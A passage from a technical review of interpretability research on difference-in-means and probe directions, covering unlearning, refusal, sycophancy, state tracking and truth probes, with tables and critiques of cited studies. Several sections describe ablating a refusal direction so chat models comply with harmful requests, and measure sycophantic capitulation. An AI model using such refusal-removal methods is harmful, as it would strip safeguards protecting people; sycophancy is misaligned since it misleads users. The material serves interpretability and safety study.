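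LUNAR and RA² do change weights, so their case is less clear. In *Nullify*'s rerun on MUSE-News, LUNAR had a privacy score of −99.8, no better than the original model. On MUSE-Books, RA² lowered the score for knowledge of the forgotten text from 59.4 to 26.6, slightly below the retrained model's 29.2, but its privacy score barely changed, from −57.5 to −58.0. Both results suggest that the forgotten text can still be identified as training data even when the models can no longer answer questions about it, though the attacks behind the privacy score detect familiarity with a text, not particular facts. Ablating $r$ in a model trained with LUNAR would test more directly whether the answers are still available. Experiments on refusal show that adding and removing a direction can have very different effects in the same model.

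## Refusal and sycophancy, where detecting, steering and removing disagree

Refusal and sycophancy come from ordinary training rather than unlearning, and researchers have tried to detect, steer and remove both with the same kind of direction. A difference-in-means direction sometimes works well for all three. Often, though, a direction that detects a behaviour and steers it strongly has little effect when ablated, and the best way to compute the direction varies between models.

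### One refusal direction in 13 chat models

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* made the best-known case for a single direction in 2024, using 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, the direction was the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses might put strain on the body. In the largest model of each family, removing the direction changed MMLU accuracy by at most 1.4 points, although TruthfulQA scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

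The researchers had one candidate direction for each layer and token position, and they kept the one with the best effects when ablated and added. The study therefore shows that some mean difference in each model controls refusal, but not that a mean difference chosen for separating the prompts well would do so. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) points out that readers often draw this broader conclusion. It measured the angle between the direction that detects a property and the one that controls it. The angle was near 0° for output format but about 83° (a cosine of 0.12) for hallucination.

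Harmful and harmless requests also differ in ways other than whether the model refuses them. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. A model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing, so a harmfulness detector would still fire.

The direction also does not account for every way a model refuses. Llama-2's default system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content. With that prompt, the 70B model complied with only 4.4% of the requests in one benchmark even after the researchers removed the direction. They suspect the model was following the prompt's instruction.

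### Several directions that also control refusal

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimising their effects instead of averaging activations. The directions they found had smaller side effects, lowering TruthfulQA scores by about 40% less on average than the mean difference did.

They then looked for cones, which are sets of directions of the form

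$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

where the $b_i$ are perpendicular and every $r$ in the set controls refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, though more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the dimension grew.

A cone doesn't by itself imply several mechanisms, because perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. If $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular, ablating $v$ leaves $h\cdot r$ unchanged at that layer, but a later layer may compute $r$ from $v$. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers. They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions satisfy it if ablating either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer.

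Several directions trained to meet this condition as closely as possible still affected refusal more than random vectors did. Each new direction tended to have a weaker effect than the one before. But on Gemma 2 2B, ablating them together had a larger effect with every direction added, and ablating four had a larger effect than ablating the mean difference. Combining mean differences from different layers brought no such gain.

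This is good evidence that a researcher can influence refusal through several fairly separate routes, but weaker evidence that the model normally uses all of them, because an optimiser will find any direction that works. The search also used target answers from the same models with the mean difference ablated or added, so every new direction was trained to reproduce the effects of the old one. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that sharing targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

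### Directions that steer alike but ablate differently

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 mean-difference directions from different kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests for help with crimes, requests too incomplete to answer, and requests that treated the model as a person. On Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6.

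The table shows some of the results. Before steering, the models refused half of the harmful test requests by design.

| Source of the direction | Qwen: refused after adding (%) | Qwen: refusals removed by ablating (%) | Gemma: refused after adding (%) | Gemma: refusals removed by ablating (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety violations | 94 | 12.5 | 100 | 1.8 |
| Help with crimes | 97 | 48.3 | 100 | 14.1 |
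| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 96 | 73.5 | 98 | 4.0 |
| Treating the model as a person | 96 | 1.3 | 100 | 0.4 |
| Incomplete requests | 50 | 1.3 | 92 | 0.0 |
| Mixture of all 11 kinds | – | 87.1 | – | 81.1 |

Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions work like one control knob. On Qwen, however, the direction for incomplete requests had no effect. Elsewhere, the models also refused nearly all harmless requests at these steering strengths, so the test could not show whether some directions cause refusal more strongly than others. The wording of the refusals did differ. Some directions made the model object on moral grounds, while others made it say that it didn't understand.

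Ablation separated the directions clearly, and the mixed one did far better than any of the others. Averaging can produce this pattern when the directions have a substantial part in common. Suppose each of the 11 directions consists of a shared part and an equally long part of its own, which gives a cosine of 0.5 between any two. Ablating one direction leaves 71% of the length of the shared component in the activation. Ablating their average leaves only 29%, because the individual parts mostly cancel.

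The individual figures need replication. Joad and colleagues also write that ablating the safety direction makes safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% on Gemma.

A refusal direction may also miss refusals for lack of knowledge, the kind that matters most for unlearning. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared prompts that models decline for lack of knowledge with prompts they decline for safety. At every layer, the activations for these two groups were less similar to each other than those for matched control prompts. The refusal test on the unlearned Llama models used harmful requests, so it might not have detected a model that had learned to say it didn't know.

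### When ablation fails

An informal 2026 post tests detection, steering and removal on the same directions, and argues that only removal shows whether the model uses a direction. It covers refusal and sycophancy in models from four families, and compares the mean difference with logistic regression. According to the post, every direction detected its behaviour on held-out data with an AUROC of at least 0.91. Steering changed the behaviour steadily as the strength rose, but the effects of removal varied much more.

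| Model and behaviour | Does ablating the mean difference reduce it? | Does ablating the logistic-regression direction reduce it? | Cosine, plain and corrected mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Yes | Yes | at least 0.92 |
| Gemma-2, refusal | No, refusals rose by 3 points | Yes | 0.54 |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Yes | No | 1.00 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | No | No at three of four checkpoints | 0.12 |

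Neither method is better overall. The Mistral result is also less surprising than it looks, because the post's table gives that mean difference an AUROC of 0.49, so it separates the groups no better than chance. This contradicts the claim that every direction could detect its behaviour, and there is little reason to expect such a direction to remove the behaviour.

The post attributes this to confounds such as formality or sentence length, as in the earlier example where the mean difference $(1,10)$ pointed mostly along an irrelevant coordinate. To correct for them, the author finds the direction $p$ along which activations vary most within the groups, projects it out and recomputes the mean difference. On Gemma-2, ablating the corrected direction lowered refusal by 17 points, whereas ablating the plain one raised it by 3.

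That reversal is the best evidence for the explanation, since removing one component gave a previously ineffective ablation a modest effect. If Gemma-2 initially refused nearly all the harmful requests, as chat models usually do, more than four-fifths of its refusals remained.

The cosine between the plain and corrected directions is weaker evidence, because it depends only on how closely $\delta$ lines up with $p$. For a projection, it equals

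$$\sqrt{1-\cos^2(\delta,p)}.$$

The values of 0.12 and 0.54 therefore imply that the plain mean difference had a cosine of about 0.99 with $p$ on Mistral and 0.84 on Gemma-2. They don't show that $p$ was irrelevant to refusal.

The $(1,10)$ example shows how the correction can go wrong. If the irrelevant second coordinate varies most within the groups, the correction removes it and leaves the causal direction, and the cosine between the old and new directions is 0.10. But if the causal coordinate varies most, the correction removes the cause and keeps the confound. The cosine is then 0.995, so the direction would count as nearly confound-free by the post's criterion.

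Large scatter also suggests another explanation for the Gemma-2 result. Setting a component to zero disrupts the model more when the component varies a lot, so ablating the plain direction may have disturbed the model in other ways. Resetting the component to its mean, and ablating random directions with similar scatter, would help test this.

The post proposes a rule based on the cosine. If the cosine is at least 0.80, researchers use the plain direction, and otherwise they use the corrected one. They then ablate that direction and check whether the confidence interval for the change excludes zero. The rule gave the right answer in all 22 test cases, 17 in which some direction reduced the behaviour and five in which none did. But the author chose the threshold on those same cases, and none of them had a cosine between 0.55 and 0.92. The author is least confident that the threshold will carry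 over to other behaviours, and this doubt is justified because a new case could easily fall inside that gap.

The final ablation is more useful because it doesn't depend on the threshold. When it fails, the post concludes that no linear direction at that layer removes the behaviour, but it tries too few directions to show this. A different layer may also work, and Wollschläger and colleagues did reduce refusal in Gemma 2 models by ablating mean differences. A later layer may also rebuild what the ablation removed, as the author acknowledges. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues more generally that ablating a single direction can't establish whether a model needs the information.

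### Sycophancy varies with the data and the model

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared the same two methods on Llama-3.1-8B. For deception and high-stakes situations, logistic regression was better at detection and the mean difference was better at steering, as earlier work would suggest, but the pattern reversed for sycophancy.

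Bajwa and Poesio attribute the reversal partly to the data. Every sycophantic reply in their training set agrees with the user, but so do 29% of the non-sycophantic ones, because the user was right. The groups' rates of agreement therefore differ by 71 percentage points, and the mean difference must contain a large component for agreement in general. Logistic regression can learn to give that component less weight. It is uncertain whether this explains the better steering, but it is a reason not to expect one method to work best for every behaviour.

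When the dataset is small, a direction can appear to detect a behavior that it doesn't detect on new data. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction that predicts when a model will give up a correct answer because the user objects. They compared episodes in which the model switched to a wrong answer with episodes in which it held firm on the same question. In a pilot with 52 episodes, the mean difference had an AUROC of 0.81 on the data used to compute it, but 0.53 on held-out questions. In the full study, the held-out AUROC was only 0.58 on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.55 on Llama-3.2-1B. The same procedure had an AUROC of 1.00 at detecting whether the user had objected at all, so it could find a direction when a clear one existed.

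In a follow-up on eight models, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) found a direction above their preset AUROC threshold of 0.70 in each of the three models with more than 3 billion parameters, but in none of the smaller ones. They then tested whether ablating the direction reduced switches to wrong answers.

| Model | Held-out AUROC | Change in switches to wrong answers (points) | 95% interval |
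|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | below 0.70 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, this is about a quarter of the switches. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that probe quality predicts whether the direction has a causal role. Three models are limited evidence for such a rule, and the intervals for the two Qwen models overlap heavily. A rough calculation from the intervals puts their difference at about one standard error, so the smaller model's direction may have had much the same effect as the larger one's. The difference from Llama is clearer, at about 2.5 standard errors.

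A direction that steers one form of sycophancy may have little effect on another. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) computed separate directions for agreeing with false facts and agreeing with opinions. On Gemma-3-12B, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each steered both forms about equally well. On Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion direction changed opinion sycophancy by 59 points, while the false-fact direction changed it by only 19.

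The part of a model where a probe detects sycophancy best can also be a poor place to change it. Bajwa and Poesio found that the best layer for steering can come well before the best layer for detection. According to Aamir and Bin Adil, *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that sycophancy was detectable across the model, but that steering worked only in a small set of middle-layer attention heads. Aamir and Bin Adil's own scan of the heads in eight models didn't reproduce the advantage of those heads, though the two experiments used different prompts and token positions.

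### A direction that mostly passes

The clarifying questions that Jalal-Kamali studied in Llama-3.3-70B are closer to refusal than to sycophancy, because the model asks a question instead of answering. The mean difference that detected these questions on held-out requests also steered the model toward or away from asking them. The model asked for clarification on none of the 50 test requests with the direction subtracted at full strength, on 40% without steering, and on 86% with the direction added at full strength.

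Ablation gave a similar answer on both halves of the data:

| Questions asked, out of 50 requests | No ablation | Mean difference ablated | Random direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half held out | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| Second half held out | 23 | 5 | 23 |

Ablating the direction removed about two-thirds of the questions in total. In the second test, 18 responses changed from a question to another kind of response, and none changed the other way. The random ablation altered the wording of more than 40 of the 50 responses in each test but hardly changed how often the model asked a question.

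At full strength, the steering vector was about as large as a typical activation, and Jalal-Kamali didn't steer with a random vector for comparison. General disruption is still an unlikely explanation, because the rate rose step by step with the strength and fell when he reversed the sign.

It is less clear what the direction represents. A probe on Llama-3.2-1B, which had written none of the responses, predicted the 70B model's behaviour with a balanced accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.87 for a probe on the 70B model itself. Both probes may partly be detecting how ambiguous the request is. If ablation made the model treat requests as less ambiguous, the model would ask fewer questions even if the direction didn't specifically represent asking them. The questions it still asked after ablation may come from other directions or from later layers rebuilding the signal.

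### A direction that removes better than it adds

Another informal 2026 post uses the contrast closest to an unlearning direction, a difference between two models given the same prompts. One was a Qwen2.5-7B model fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, and the other was the clean model it came from. The author ablated the direction in the fine-tuned model and added it to the clean one. A language model then judged the answers to 15 medical questions without being told which model wrote them.

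| Model and intervention | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad model | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Bad model, direction ablated | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Clean model | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean model, direction added | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Clean model, random direction added | 12 | 2 | 1 |

On a larger set of 36 questions, ablation raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 10, while the clean model gave 30. Copying the outputs of 17 attention heads from the clean model into the bad one raised the number to 27, so a large part of the bad behaviour lay outside the single direction. Even putting three examples of safe answers in the prompt worked better than ablation, with 23 safe answers.

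When the model wrote advice, adding the direction produced only one more unsafe answer than adding a random vector of the same size. With 15 questions, the difference between 9 and 12 safe answers could easily be chance too. The direction had a much larger effect on how the model ranked options in a multiple-choice test. The clean model's average preference for the safe option, measured in logits (the scores that a model turns into probabilities), fell from 25.1 to −0.2 with the direction but only to 19.9 with the random vector.

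The author suggests that fine-tuning created no new mechanism and instead changed the balance among parts the model already had. Removing a direction could then restore the balance, while adding it would not be enough to produce the behaviour. Some of the evidence fits, since the parts whose weights changed most were not those that most affected the answers. But this explanation is a guess, and a simpler possibility is that one average vector can't supply the particular errors that make medical advice dangerous.

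In an unlearned model, this asymmetry may be weaker or even reversed. A vector added to the base model only has to stop it from answering correctly, not make it produce fluent, specific mistakes. In *Nullify*'s control experiment, a random vector was enough to stop correct answers. Ablation is less likely to restore them by accident.

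## State-tracking tasks, where removing a probe's direction leaves the information

Ablation comes closer than the other tests to showing whether a model needs a direction, but only if it removes the information from the layer, which researchers seldom check. *Refit the Probe* runs this check on models with tasks simple enough that anyone can compute the correct internal state at every token. In nearly every case, a new probe could still read the state after the old probe's direction was removed. Those directions came from logistic regression. Difference-in-means directions avoid part of this objection, but the way researchers usually ablate them limits how much.

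### A new probe after the ablation

State tracking means keeping a running total while reading. In the parity task, the model reads zeros and ones and reports after each symbol whether the number of ones so far is odd. In the permutation task, each symbol rearranges three objects, and the model reports which of the six orders they are now in. In the bracket task, the model reports how many brackets are open, from 0 to 10.

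The study trained 60 four-layer models, covering five kinds of network with four training runs of each kind per task. One kind was a transformer. The others, including Mamba, pass information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Each activation had 128 numbers.

To check whether ablating a probe's direction removes the information, the researcher fits a new probe to the ablated activations. For bracket depth in the transformer's first layer, accuracy was 1.000 both before and after ablation. For parity in Mamba's last layer, it was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. In 58 of the 60 models, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. A probe for several classes has several directions, and a new probe could still recover the information after all of them were removed at once.

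The effect on the models' accuracy varied much more. Removing one direction lowered accuracy by up to about a third in the bracket models, but by at most 4.9% in the parity and permutation models. An appendix gives losses of 19% and 32% for parity in two of the small models, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. Neither result shows whether the models' answers depend on the information, because the information was still present after the direction was removed.

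### A value written twice

*Refit the Probe* explains this with a model that stores a yes-or-no value $y$ in two coordinates, $h = (y, y)$. If the probe reads only the first coordinate, ablating its direction gives $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read $y$ from the second. The ablation makes the model fail if later layers use the first coordinate, even though $y$ is still available. If they use the second, the ablation has no effect, even though the model depends on $y$.

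Ablating the mean difference works better here. The group means are $(0,0)$ for $y=0$ and $(1,1)$ for $y=1$, so their difference is $(1,1)$, and ablating that direction removes both copies of $y$.

Ordinary logistic regression would probably find $(1,1)$ too, because its penalty on large weights favours spreading them evenly over identical copies. In a more realistic example of the problem, one copy is noisier. If the copies have independent noise with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, the best classifier gives the cleaner copy four times the weight, so its direction is $(4,1)$. Ablating that direction leaves the groups 3.7 standard deviations apart, and a new probe can still classify about 97% of cases correctly. Ablating $(1,1)$ instead leaves no gap between the means.

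### Removing directions until no probe works

If one direction isn't enough, a researcher can continue. Iterative nullspace projection, the repeated procedure from the earlier BERT experiment, works like this:

1. Fit a linear probe to the activations.
2. Remove the probe's direction from them.
3. Fit a new probe to what remains, and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than chance, or when a preset limit is reached.
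5. Ablate all the collected directions together while the model runs.

Researchers developed the procedure in 2020 to remove bias from models' representations. A year later, Elazar and colleagues made it part of amnesic probing, a method for testing whether a language model uses a property such as part of speech. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) describe the steps in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. The researcher removes the property, measures how much worse the model predicts words, and compares this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. The researcher then adds the correct labels back to see whether performance recovers.

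The random comparison matters because deleting dozens of directions can damage a model whatever they encode. *Refit the Probe* expresses the damage as the share of the accuracy above chance that the model loses:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before} - \text{chance}}.$$

The table gives averages over four training runs. Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M are small pretrained language models that the study fine-tuned on the same tasks.

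| Task and model | Directions removed | Share lost, probe directions | Share lost, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, small transformer | 96 of 128 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Parity, small Mamba | 72 of 128 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Brackets, small transformer | 32 of 128 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Brackets, small transformer | 100 of 128 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 140 of 768 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 255 of 768 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
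| Brackets, Pythia-160M | 256 of 768 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Brackets, Mamba-130M | 256 of 768 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

This reverses the earlier conclusion for parity in the pretrained models. Ablating a single direction had lowered Pythia's accuracy by at most 3.6% on average at any layer, and Mamba's by 0.02% at the layer where parity was easiest to read. Removing many directions eliminated 0.71 of Pythia's accuracy above chance and 0.89 of Mamba's, while removing random subspaces of the same size eliminated less than 0.03. The runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia. Removal was also incomplete, since only 4 of the 16 pretrained runs reached chance within the limit of 256 directions. The study therefore treats the losses as lower bounds.

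The parity results warrant caution for a more basic reason. In most models, parity first became fully readable at or near the last layer, so the study removed it there. After the last layer, the model only normalises the activation and applies a linear output map. Erasing everything a linear probe can read there will therefore almost inevitably ruin the answers, however the model computed them.

This also makes one of the small Mamba runs puzzling. The accuracy of a new probe on the last layer had fallen almost to chance, yet the model still solved the parity task. If the output map could produce the answer, there must have been a nearly linear rule for computing it, which the new probe did not recover.

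The bracket results are better evidence that a model uses the information a probe can read, because the small transformer still had three layers left when the study removed the information about depth. Removing 32 directions reduced its accuracy above chance by 83%, compared with 4% for random directions. The comparison is much less clear with 100 directions, because removing random ones also reduced it by 59%.

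Random removal is probably harmless for parity because the model only has to tell two states apart. Deleting 96 random directions out of 128 still leaves about half the length of the difference between the two states. Bracket depth has 11 possible values, which are easier to confuse. The random subspaces match the probe subspaces only in the number of directions, so they may contain much less of the activations' variation. For single directions, the study did test random ones with similar variance, and removing them did almost no damage.

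The layer where a probe read the state best was again a poor guide to where ablation would harm the model. In Mamba-130M, the probe for bracket depth was most accurate (99.0%) at the last layer, where ablating its direction lowered performance by 0.7%. Four layers earlier, the same kind of ablation lowered performance by 46%.

### What remains of the objection for mean differences

Ablating a mean difference makes the group means equal, so it should leave a new linear probe little to use at that layer. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues tested this in BERT by removing, for each grammatical class, the difference between its mean and the mean of all the other classes. For the three properties in the table, this method needed 41, 45 and 12 directions, compared with 779, 765 and 240 for nullspace projection.

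| Accuracy (%) | Grammatical relations | Detailed parts of speech | Broad parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common class | 11.4 | 13.2 | 31.8 |
| Probe before removal | 76.8 | 90.0 | 92.4 |
| New probe after nullspace projection | 9.7 | 10.8 | 33.9 |
| New probe after removing mean differences | 14.3 | 16.7 | 24.1 |
| Predicting words before removal | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
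| Predicting words after nullspace projection | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| Predicting words after as many random removals | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Predicting words after removing mean differences | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| Predicting words after as many random removals | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |

After removing the mean differences, new probes scored close to or below what always guessing the most common class would score. The removal still hurt word prediction much more than random removal did, which is good evidence that BERT uses the grammatical information. For broad parts of speech, the damage fell mainly on words such as determiners and conjunctions, which should depend most on grammar. Accuracy on verbs didn't change.

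Nullspace projection failed the random comparison on two of the three properties, but the comparison had little chance of working there. If the model was the usual base version of BERT, with 768 numbers per activation, removing 779 random directions would erase the whole activation.

Adding the correct labels back after removing the mean differences raised word prediction to about 97%, above the original 94%. The labels must therefore have supplied more than the ablation removed, so this step is weaker evidence than the random comparison.

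The objection in *Refit the Probe* is therefore much weaker against a mean difference at the layer where the researcher computed it. But several of the studies described earlier, including Jalal-Kamali's on clarifying questions and Arditi and Chughtai's on RMU, computed a direction at one layer and ablated it at every layer. At the other layers, the group means may differ along another direction, which the ablation leaves in place. A new probe could succeed there, as it did in the state-tracking models. Fitting a probe at each layer while the ablation runs would show whether one does. This check matters most when ablation restores none of an unlearned model's answers, because the suppression may have survived the ablation.

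### An intervention that uses a dormant route

An intervention can also change the output in the expected way without touching the pathway that the model normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

The output ignores the first coordinate. The second is always 0 in normal use, but changing it would affect the output. Only the third carries $x$ to the output.

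The direction $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ leaves out the third coordinate. On the input 1, the network's activation is $h = (1,0,1)$. Makelov and colleagues replace the component along $v$ with its value from another run. If the other input was 5, the activation becomes $(3,2,1)$ and the output is $4+1 = 5$, as though $v$ carried the input. The output changes because the replacement activates the second coordinate, which the network never normally uses.

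Directional ablation is just as misleading here. It turns $(1,0,1)$ into $(0.5,-0.5,1)$, and the output becomes $-1+1 = 0$. A researcher would conclude that the network needs $v$, although the third coordinate still holds the input. A new probe would reveal the mistake by recovering the input from that coordinate.

A mean difference avoids this problem. Between inputs 1 and 5 it is $(4,0,4)$, where the second component is zero because that coordinate doesn't vary. A direction found by optimising its effect on the output can still include such a coordinate. So can a mean difference taken from different prompts, such as LUNAR's vector for questions the model declines, because those prompts may activate coordinates that are inactive on the forget set.

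Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the roles in this small network depend partly on the choice of coordinates, so they also looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something away, the model should predict that he gives it to Mary. They optimised a direction inside the layer-8 MLP to make the model choose the wrong name. Swapping the component along that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but swapping the entire MLP activation slightly increased that preference.

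A single direction shouldn't achieve what the whole activation can't, unless the intervention is creating an effect of its own. Much of this direction lay in the null space of the MLP's output map, and removing that part reduced the effect to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream, by contrast, reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it, and by 127.5% after a similar correction. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to this illusion, which is reassuring for unlearning directions because researchers usually compute them there.

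### Features behind a probe and features behind the answer

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce a probe's score. Their probes were mean differences for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. They approximated each model's MLPs with a large set of separate features, then traced which features contributed to the probe's score and which to the most likely next token.

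They then removed either the features that appeared in only one of the two traces or the features that appeared in both. The table shows how often each removal changed Gemma-2-2B's most likely next token.

| Concept | Probe-only features removed (%) | Output-only features removed (%) | Shared features removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0 | 100 | 38 |
| Sentiment | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 92 | 17 |
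| Truthfulness | 25 | 100 | 67 |

For toxicity, removing the probe-only features lowered the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing any top tokens. Removing the output-only features changed every top token but left the score at 101.8. On Llama-3.2-1B, removing the probe-only features likewise never changed the top token, while removing the output-only features always did.

Palit and colleagues conclude that representing a concept and producing a token are separable computations. Their experiment shows that a mean difference can lose much of its signal without any change in the next token, but their choice of features may exaggerate the contrast. A feature counts as probe-only if it contributes little to the top token in the trace, so removing it should seldom change that token. They also removed more output-only than probe-only features from Gemma, about 350 against 190 for toxicity,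 and they report a comparison with the unaltered model, not with the effect of removing random features. General damage to the model could account for some of the changes in the second column.

The shared features are a reason not to treat the probe's direction as a by-product. For truthfulness, removing them reduced the probe's score by 93% and changed two-thirds of the top tokens. The next token alone is also a narrow measure of behaviour, because a model that no longer registered a comment as toxic might begin its reply the same way but continue it differently.

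### A truth probe in Minerva-7B

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, studied Minerva-7B, a model trained from scratch on Italian and English. They gave it 25 facts, each with a falsehood presented in five ways. The model accepted 18 falsehoods when the question presupposed them, as in a question about the population of London, capital of France. It accepted only one to four in each of the other versions, which stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth.

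In 25 of the 29 wrong answers, the correct name was still readable in the late layers. Davide and Collovà ablated five directions on those 25 prompts, at every token position in layers 19 to 29. One direction came from a logistic-regression probe that distinguished true from false premises, and another was random. The other three came from the model's mapping between activations and words, and each corresponded to a particular name or word.

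| Direction ablated | Correct answers restored, out of 25 | Answers changed at all |
|---|---|---|
| False name | 11 | 22 |
| True name | 0 | 12 |
| Unrelated word | 0 | 3 |
| Random | 0 | 7 |
| Truth probe | 0 | 3 |

The false name's direction had a specific effect, although it also made three answers worse. Two human annotators judged the answers for the false name's direction and the random direction without knowing which direction had produced each one. Of the 25 prompts, 18 took the falsehood for granted, so the result may not extend to other kinds of misleading question.

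Davide and Collovà take the failure of their ablation to restore the true answer as proof that a readable distinction need not control what the model writes. They may well be right, but the ablation is a poor test of that claim. The probe reached 77% accuracy at layer 10 but only about 61% in the layers where they ablated it, and a new probe might still have recovered the information afterward. More importantly, the probe detects that a premise is false. Removing that information would, if anything, make the model more likely to accept the falsehood, so there was little reason to expect the true answer to return. A better test would ablate the probe's direction on questions where the model does correct the falsehood, and check whether it stops doing so.
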